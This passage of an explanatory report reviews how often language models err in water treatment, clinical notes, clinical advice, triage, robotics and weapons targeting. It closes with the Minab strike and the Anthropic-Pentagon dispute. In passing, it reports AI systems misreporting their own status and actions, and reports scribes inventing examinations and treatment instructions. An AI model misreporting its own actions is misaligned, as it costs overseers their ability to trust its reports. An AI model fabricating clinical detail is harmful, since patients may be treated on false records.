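The first two columns come from the runs without a stated penalty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied on accuracy and had almost as many wrong answers as right ones, so their net scores were close to zero. Telling the models about the penalty helped all four, and Grok 4 gained 20 points.

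The experiment also tested a precaution: the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't include the scoring rule, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but its correct answers also fell from 71% to 61%, so someone choosing by accuracy would have rejected the safer version. When the prompt included the rule, the precaution raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

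The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty $L$ rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores without the precaution. A program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher. A score is negative when there are fewer than $L$ correct answers for each wrong one, or equivalently when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below $L/(1+L)$. So at a penalty of 9, where the instructions called for more than 90% confidence, the models were right less than 90% of the time on the questions they chose to answer.

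These results come from older models, and current ones may judge their own confidence better. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty in ordinary conversation, so the test does not measure how a model behaves without one. This limitation matters less for the plant, which writes the assistant's prompt and can include a threshold every time. The plant would still have to check that the assistant follows the threshold, which takes thousands of answers when the threshold is 99.9%.

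Some benchmarks report a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. This measure is not a substitute for counting errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

### Building a test for one plant

No published benchmark contains the plant's own logs, so the plant has to build its own test. The test should use cases from past shifts, keep the operators' abbreviations and typing errors, and leave out anything recorded after the decision. An engineer then works out an acceptable range of doses for each case and lists the facts the answer must include, such as a faulty sensor. Some cases should lack a necessary reading, so that the only correct response is to abstain.

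Asking the operators whether they find the assistant reliable is quicker, but it measures perceived reliability rather than how often the assistant is wrong. Müller and colleagues developed a ten-item questionnaire for this and tried it with 193 people. They state that nobody has yet compared its scores with an objective count of errors. The questionnaire could help the plant find confusing wording, but operators cannot report errors they did not notice.

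The plant also needs to weight errors by harm. Suppose over 1,000 cases assistant A gives two dangerous doses and 40 harmless false remarks, while assistant B gives six dangerous doses and five harmless false remarks. B has far fewer hallucinations, 11 against 42. But if a dangerous dose counts 100 times as much as a false remark, A's weighted total is 240 and B's is 605. The choice of 100 is a judgement, so the plant should check how much the result depends on it. Here B would have the lower total only if a dangerous dose counted less than about nine times as much as a false remark.

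Rare conditions need more than their natural share of cases. If the river is muddy on 5% of mornings, a random sample of 800 would contain only about 40 muddy ones. The plant could instead test 400 clear mornings and 400 muddy ones. Suppose it finds two wrong doses in the first group and 20 in the second. The raw total, 22 out of 800, gives an error rate of 2.75%, which is far too high for normal operation because the test contains so many muddy mornings. Weighting each group by how often it occurs gives

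$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 5\% \approx 0.7\%.$$

The weighted rate is better for estimating errors per year, but the plant should also keep the separate figures because they show that the assistant is ten times as likely to be wrong on a muddy morning. The plant might decide not to use it on those mornings.

Each case should run several times with the settings the plant will use. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's overall score hardly changed over ten runs, which justifies a single run for ranking models. But individual answers can change between runs while the average stays stable, as long as about as many get better as get worse. At the plant, a case that fails once in ten runs is dangerous, and a single run would usually miss the failure. Rewording each case also helps expose such failures. Kim and colleagues found that labels settle after about ten rewordings, so ten may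 be a reasonable number to try.

Repeated runs do not replace new cases, however. If the plant runs $n$ cases $m$ times each, and results for the same case have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With 500 cases, ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 900, not 5,000.

Finally, every rate needs a confidence interval. Two wrong doses in 400 clear mornings give an estimate of 0.5%, but the 95% interval is about 0.1% to 1.8%. For the muddy mornings, the interval is about 3% to 8%. It would take tens of thousands of cases to show that the assistant meets the plant's target, but very few to show that it doesn't. If the assistant gave only one wrong dose in 18,250, the chance of seeing even one in 400 representative cases would be about 2%.

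## Errors found in medical use

Doctors have tested language models on writing notes, transcribing speech, and advising clinicians and the public. Error rates vary widely, partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers count errors differently. For medical summaries alone, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies.

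### Writing clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician should check before signing. The task resembles summarising a shift log and leads to the same kinds of error.

The lowest rate in that range comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts for GPT-4, by having each write notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of the 450 notes with the transcript. Of the 12,999 sentences, 1.47% were hallucinations, and 44% of these were major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and 17% of these omissions were major.

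Asgari and colleagues conclude that a single hallucination is more likely to cause harm than a single omission. But the doctors counted 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, so a patient was more than three times as likely to be affected by a major omission. Reporting the rate per sentence also makes hallucinations seem rarer than they were. The rate was 1.47%, but an average note had 29 sentences, so there were roughly two hallucinations in every five notes.

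Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured the share of notes that contained errors. They ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each one that seemed important. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Doctors checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 out of 33.

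Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the three products also described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note included an examination section describing the patient's rash. This probably happened because clinical notes usually contain an examination, which makes a description of one a likely continuation whether or not it took place. The study did not test this explanation. Another doctor reading the note would assume that a colleague had seen the rash.

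Some of the errors reflect the test conditions. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and excluding the invented names and dates that a record might have prevented lowers the rate to 24.8%. The reviewers' instructions affected the rate far more. When Fox and colleagues re-examined a fifth of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strictly the reviewing models defined an error. The headline figure of one note in three relies on a strict definition, so it is best read as the share of notes with errors that are hard to dispute.

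The best evidence from real visits comes from July and August 2024, when 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the assessed drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3% of the assessed drafts, the doctor found an error that could have seriously harmed the patient if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another included an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. If the same rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained an error this serious. This estimate is rough because the doctors had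 volunteered for the pilot and judged notes from their own visits.

A one-word error can be serious. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that reported a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe". Errors also reach patients. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and then found that a medical letter about her reported drug use that had never happened.

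Doctors' notes also contain mistakes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per note. Their best language-model set-up averaged about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note. Across its 25 notes, two of the three hallucinations were major, but none of the omissions was. The comparison with doctors is limited because the researchers repeatedly adjusted the prompts while testing on the same transcripts, and different reviewers counted the human errors. Having the model list the facts before writing the note, which might be expected to help, increased major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47.

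Two direct comparisons cited by Fox and colleagues are less favourable to AI scribes. Palm and colleagues, who worked for a scribe vendor, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. Reddy and colleagues tested 11 products and 18 human note-takers on the same five cases, and blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. It seems too early to say that AI scribes are more accurate than the people they replace, although many users like them. According to *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, of 141 British GPs who used scribes in August 2025, 55% rated the notes better than standard ones and 32% saw errors often or always.

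### Transcribing speech

Before a language model can write a clinical note, speech-recognition software has to transcribe the conversation, and it can make errors too. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, produced whole phrases or sentences that no one had said in about 1% of the audio clips they tested.

Scribes have since spread through ordinary practice, and recent complaints are often about misheard names. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 products are in use and that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found them mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. Healthwatch England says in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that it began its research after patients raised concerns about errors in their records, which suggests that clinicians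 miss some errors when they check the records.

In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a Dutch cardiology clinic describe errors made by their AI scribe. It turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. Nobody is likely to act on either error. The clinic also caught one that could have done more harm: the scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had only described their cancer history to the cardiologist.

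Plausible substitutions are more dangerous because they look normal on the page. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or about 2%. It replaced one of the two drugs in a combined prostate medicine with a different drug, recorded a 145 mg product as 160 mg, and wrote that a patient with a prawn allergy had no known allergies.

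Even a perfect transcription can produce a false note if the speaker is wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreting mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. In the 10 cases where the interpreter misreported the patient's words, one scribe repeated the mistake 8 times and the other all 10 times. Checking the notes against the interpreter's words would not have caught these mistakes.

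### Advising clinicians

The most thorough evidence on advice comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments. Researchers have studied the tool in three ways.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from mid-2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. The physicians found hallucinations in 50 responses, or 3.4%. In one, the model expanded "FGC", the officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

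Potentially harmful recommendations appeared in 115 responses, or 7.8%. Even if every hallucination had been harmful, hallucinations would account for fewer than half of these responses. The most common faults were recommending an unsuitable medicine, in 54 responses, and failing to mention a critical alternative diagnosis, in 37. Only six involved a wrong or unsafe dose. A hospital that measured only hallucinations would therefore miss most of the potentially harmful advice.

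The officers' own notes were worse. Before they saw any advice, 37% of their notes raised a safety concern, and in 9% of visits the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. These percentages don't show that the model would be a safer clinician, because it was commenting on work an officer had already done. The effect on the final notes is more informative. Of these, 67 included all or part of the harmful advice, while in 118 visits the tool reduced or removed a risk in the officer's original plan. This is a net improvement by number of visits, but the count doesn't reflect how serious each change was. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

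Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal, with red interrupting the officer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

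The officers' error rate without help can be calculated from those numbers. One fewer error per 18.1 visits is a drop of 5.5 percentage points, and if that is 16% of the original rate, the original rate was about 35%. The same calculation for treatment gives about 55%. These high rates reflect the standard the physicians applied as well as the officers' work, but they make it easier to see how a fallible tool could still be useful.

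Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study. The physicians also judged care from the written notes, so if the tool prompted fuller notes, the scores could overstate the improvement in care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, but the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure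 were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

In absolute terms, the tool might prevent up to 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. It found clearer improvements in the officers' work. Reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents a patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

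The safety results are somewhat reassuring. Reviewers judged 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and they attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events in the trial to the tool. Finding no events attributed to the tool among 4,693 patients shows only that the true rate is probably below about one in 1,560, by the rule of three. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

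Averages can hide large benefits to individuals. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. She says she would have missed it on any other day and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. In a more ordinary case from the 2024 review, the tool prompted an officer to correct a two-year-old's dose of cetirizine, an allergy medicine.

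GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so these results may understate what current ones can do. But Penda's low hallucination rate may not carry over to harder work. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which concerns strokes, models working alone hallucinated in 33.6% of cases on average and omitted something in 38.5%. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan comparison on written cases in which models beat local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. This doesn't show that models would do as well in practice, because a written case includes facts that a clinician would have to draw out of the patient.

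### False details in the question

Clinicians sometimes give a language model wrong information. Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested the effect in 2025 with 300 invented cases, each containing one false detail, such as a nonexistent condition or laboratory test. According to the software vendor Respan, six models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 65.9% of their answers. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* puts the highest rate at 82%. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt cut the average to 44.2%, but changing the temperature made no difference.

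A larger model did not solve the problem. Respan reports that in a follow-up with the same method, GPT-5 accepted the false detail 65% of the time and the older GPT-4o 53%. This is probably because text naming a disease is normally followed by text about that disease. Few doctors write down a condition that doesn't exist, so training data contains few examples of anyone objecting to one.

Every test case contained a planted mistake, so the 65.9% is not an overall error rate. If one question in 100 contained such a mistake, a model that accepted two-thirds of them would give about seven misleading answers per 1,000 questions as a result. Real medical notes rarely contain invented diseases, but doctors do mistype results and copy old diagnoses from one note to the next. A model that builds on these mistakes makes them look independently confirmed.

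### Advising the public and judging urgency

When a patient asks a chatbot for help, there may be no clinician to check the answer. The most important part of that answer is often how soon to seek care, a judgement called triage. Recommending too little urgency is called under-triage.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

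The worst case involved a patient with asthma who had used an inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then discounted it on the grounds that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and the patient could still speak in full sentences. This kind of error is harder for a frightened patient to detect than an answer that misses the warning sign altogether.

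The well-known 52% under-triage rate is based on 64 responses to four cases, which covered only asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. If results for the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 64 responses provide only about as much information as eight independent ones. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged in another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but struggle with those still developing.

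The format of the test also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on the basic versions of the same cases. The models under-triaged 17% of emergencies in the original format and 50% when they answered in their own words. In every free-text error, the model recommended getting care the same day, which the graders put in the 24-to-48-hour category.

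Models sometimes do better when they can answer in free text. In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-5.2 recognised an asthma emergency in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that no single percentage describes these systems. But part of the problem is real whatever the format, because telling someone whose breathing is failing to wait for an afternoon appointment would be wrong in either case.

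*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each model.

| Model | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

All three did worse on the cases where delay was most dangerous. Each figure in the last column comes from 50 responses, so the true rate behind the 8% could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% for AI triage tools. None of the studies it covered reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools.

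Language models also often overstate how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, though it never recommended going to an emergency department in those cases. Overstating urgency wastes appointments but is much safer than understating it.

Irrelevant or misleading details can change a language model's medical advice. In borderline cases, a remark that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Slightly more than half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within what doctors considered acceptable.

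ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses to one version of a case about a patient with suicidal thoughts. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk, the banner appeared in none of the 16 responses. Other chatbots also handle such cases unevenly. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in eight and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in four.

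Written cases probably make the chatbots look better than they are in one respect, because they give exact symptoms and sometimes test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. However, a chatbot in ordinary use can ask for missing information. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which discusses a randomised study of the public by Bean and colleagues, advises patients not to use publicly available language models for diagnosis or triage for now. It says clinicians are better at diagnosing patients from incomplete and disorganised accounts.

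## Errors found in industrial plants, transport and weapons

Most of the public evidence on language models in industrial plants, transport and weapons comes from simulations and short demonstrations. These show what a model can do, but they reveal much less about how often it would injure someone in daily use. In medicine, by contrast, researchers have followed thousands of real patients whose clinicians used a language model.

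### Plants, power grids and air traffic control

Industry mostly uses language models to handle text. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would use a generative AI tool to search the plant's technical documents. Siemens sells an assistant that helps maintenance technicians trace faults. In 2025, California's grid operator planned to pilot software that uses generative AI to read outage reports. None of these tools moves a control rod or trips a breaker, which fits the view of CISA and its partners that language models belong on the business side of a plant.

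Language models also make errors when working with long documents. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, met every criterion in 31% of attempts at GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents, compared with 27% for its predecessor. A model can score 31% while meeting about 91% of the individual criteria. A maintenance answer that met 91% of its criteria would look nearly complete, but it might omit the instruction to isolate a pump before opening it.

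Tests of control are mostly simulated. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on operating simple simulated machines, for example by balancing a pendulum. These machines are a little like a water plant, because sensor readings contain nearly everything the controller needs. With one exception, newer models did little better than older ones on their first attempt at the pendulum and a pinball-like game. They improved mostly on later attempts. This pattern is worrying for a water plant, because a wrong dose on the first attempt would already have gone into the pipes.

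Language models are too slow for some uses. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 decisions a second, but the models Berman and colleagues tested made fewer than one every two seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models computed each action. Chlorine levels change slowly enough for a model at that speed to keep up, but the equipment that protects a power line has to act within a fraction of a second.

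A language model that is too slow to control a machine directly can instead write a program to control it, and the model plays no part once the program is running. All the models tested struggled to control a four-legged robot's motors directly, but many wrote programs that kept it balanced for the nearly two seconds the test required. Engineers can also read such a program and test it in simulation before connecting it to a machine.

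In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) connected language models to an air traffic simulator and had them steer aircraft out of imminent conflicts. The best set-up resolved 119 of 120 conflicts. That is impressive for models of that time, but a control centre that relied on it for one such conflict a day would still have about three unresolved conflicts a year. With only 120 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.6%.

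### Robots and vehicles

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) is the broadest recent test of language models as robot controllers. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and light industrial tasks. It practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

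Failure rates varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, and every model reached the goal in every navigation run. Those four tasks therefore seem to account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, which leaves 21 successes in 60 attempts at the other six tasks. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack. No model ended a laundry attempt with any items in the washing machine.

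Results on physical robots are also improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate a real two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

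These percentages are hard to compare, because results depend heavily on how a model is connected to the robot. When Berman and colleagues had models direct every movement of a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, the best model completed 5.5% and several completed none. Models did much better when a separate network, trained on robot movements, controlled the arm and the language model only supervised.

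Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, that model controlled a humanoid's arms and hands while a second model kept track of the job. The robot picked loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The trial is a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how many attempts it included or how long it lasted (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

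The missing number of attempts matters because if the robot succeeded 48 times out of 50, its true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, but with 960 successes out of 1,000 the range would be about 3% to 5%. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. If the 96% applies to single brackets, a container of ten would be completely right only about two-thirds of the time. The figure does not carry over to other jobs either. The same model swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% of attempts and took down a hanging mug in 75%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

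Road vehicles provide much more experience of AI in public use, but little of it involves language models. Cummings wrote in 2025 that self-driving cars did not contain generative AI, "at least for now". Their failures are still instructive. In March 2023 a self-driving Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software effectively filtered out the rear section. In several other crashes, a truck reversed to make a tight turn and hit a self-driving car that had not backed up. Most human drivers would have backed up to give the truck room.

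### What these rates mean for a safety function

The least demanding safety integrity level, SIL 1, allows a safety function that is needed at most once a year to fail up to one time in ten. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 39 times in 100. An emergency shut-off that failed as often would have nearly four times the failure rate that SIL 1 allows.

The hourly SIL scale applies to the production-line result because a sorting robot works all day. One failure in 25 is within the SIL 1 range only on the per-demand scale, which is for systems that are rarely called on. If the robot picks one bracket a minute, it fails 2.4 times an hour, while SIL 1 permits at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The robot would meet that limit only if no more than one in 240,000 of its failures could hurt someone.

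The 96% figure measures how useful the robot is, while the safety of the people beside it depends mostly on other equipment. A bracket in the wrong container injures nobody, and a later inspection can catch it, so sorting brackets is not a safety function. Stopping the arm when a person comes within reach is a safety function, and a light curtain, which cuts the power when somebody breaks a beam, can do that however well the robot sorts.

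A model that decides when to stop a task could cause harm by stopping late. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's model identified the right moment to switch or end a task, such as pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. At 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late would spill about 48 millilitres, which could injure someone if the liquid were concentrated acid.

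Benchmarks also define success by the needs of the task. The humanoid test counts watering plants as a success if the robot spills up to 20% of the water. It gives partial credit too, so GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 overall with 61 complete successes. In an industrial plant, a half-closed valve would not count as a partial success. A perfect score over ten attempts is weaker evidence than it appears, because a robot that fails a quarter of the time will still get ten out of ten in about one test in 18. Showing with 95% confidence that a function fails in fewer than one in ten demands takes 29 attempts without a failure.

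### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

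That last figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline goes further, since AI is one of four causes and the Pentagon has published no conclusion. An independent investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post). In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing pressure from Congress. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's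 Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

The AI in question is Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven began as a project to recognise objects in drone footage and is not itself a language model, but it reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

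Nothing published so far answers that question. Claude may have had no part in selecting the site, it may have hallucinated a detail about the building, or it may have accurately summarised a record that was years out of date. In the last case, a test of faithfulness would have found no error. Bloomberg's account of old intelligence and old images fits an outdated record at least as well as a hallucination, but it fits a failure that involved no language model equally well.

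By late March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If so, the strike is as much evidence about how people use recommendations under pressure as it is about software. The deaths at Minab should not be attributed to hallucination until the Pentagon publishes its review.

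### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The strike came one day after a deadline in a dispute over the military's use of Claude. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had reportedly demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems by the afternoon of Friday 27 February. Anthropic maintained that AI was not suitable for autonomous operations or mass surveillance. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose members study how people work with machines, states in *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) that Anthropic lost its government contracts and that the government labelled it a "supply chain risk".

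HFES sides with Anthropic and considers Anthropic's position consistent with the scientific record. On autonomous operations, this is a claim about reliability that tests can support or refute. HFES's evidence includes studies in which AI systems made up facts and misreported their own status and actions. Mass surveillance is a different kind of issue because better accuracy would remove some objections, such as the risk of false accusations, but make others more serious by letting a government watch people more effectively.

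In *Code Red for Humanity?*, written two days before the deadline, Marcus (2026) also treated the dispute as one about reliability. A psychologist and longstanding critic of generative AI, he argued that the technology is nowhere near reliable enough for life-or-death decisions. His new evidence was a study in which Keith Payne ran language models through simulated nuclear crises. By Marcus's account of the press coverage, several models chose the nuclear option in 95% of cases. The result is alarming, but the study tested the models' judgement rather than their accuracy, since a model could get every fact about a crisis right and still recommend a nuclear strike.

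The dispute is also less relevant to Minab than its timing suggests. If Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision, the strike was not autonomous, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous operations would not have prevented it.

### Cummings's proposed ban

Cummings proposes a much wider restriction, under which generative AI would have no influence on the control, supervision or direction of any weapon until researchers can reliably predict its hallucinations and developers have real-world test facilities. She extends this to every safety-critical system, which would rule out the chlorine assistant too.

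Her argument rests on four levels of reasoning: skill, rules, knowledge and expertise. A drone uses skill to stay balanced in flight and rules to follow a mission checklist. It needs knowledge when no rule fits, as in 2023, when a Russian jet dumped fuel on a US drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, and the US Air Force lost it. Her example of expertise, the highest level, comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when the US bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign outside in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. The US said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still argue over whether it was a legitimate target.

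Cummings argues that weapons often require the upper two levels of reasoning, where information is missing or deceptive, and that language models only imitate reasoning at those levels. A hallucination adds false information to an already uncertain situation. She doubts that human supervision would help much, because the decisions are made quickly, and frequent false information would overload the supervisors.

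Much of her evidence comes from GPT-4, a model from 2023. She cites studies in which it planned successfully without substantial human help in about 12% of attempts and found a route in 10.3%, or 14.7% with a visual aid. Her conclusion from such results that spatial planning is well beyond generative AI is now too strong, because all the models in the humanoid test walked to their goal every time. However, Berman and colleagues found in July that models still failed at tasks that needed a stable memory of a space or a long plan made in advance.

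Her figures for hallucination are also out of date, but the tendency behind them persists in newer models than GPT-4. When GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model until September 2026, failed to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 92% of the time instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra got more questions right and reduced this rate to 51%. That is rapid progress, but the rate is still about half for one of the strongest models of 2026.

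The comparison with self-driving cars has more serious problems. Cummings uses it because no public data exist on generative AI in weapons. But by her own account the cars ran on a different kind of AI, so their crashes don't show how often a language model invents things. Her figures are also only shares of crashes, with about 10% coming from missed objects, for instance, and about twice as many from false detections. Without the distance driven, or the crash record of human drivers on the same streets, these shares can't show whether the cars are too dangerous to use.

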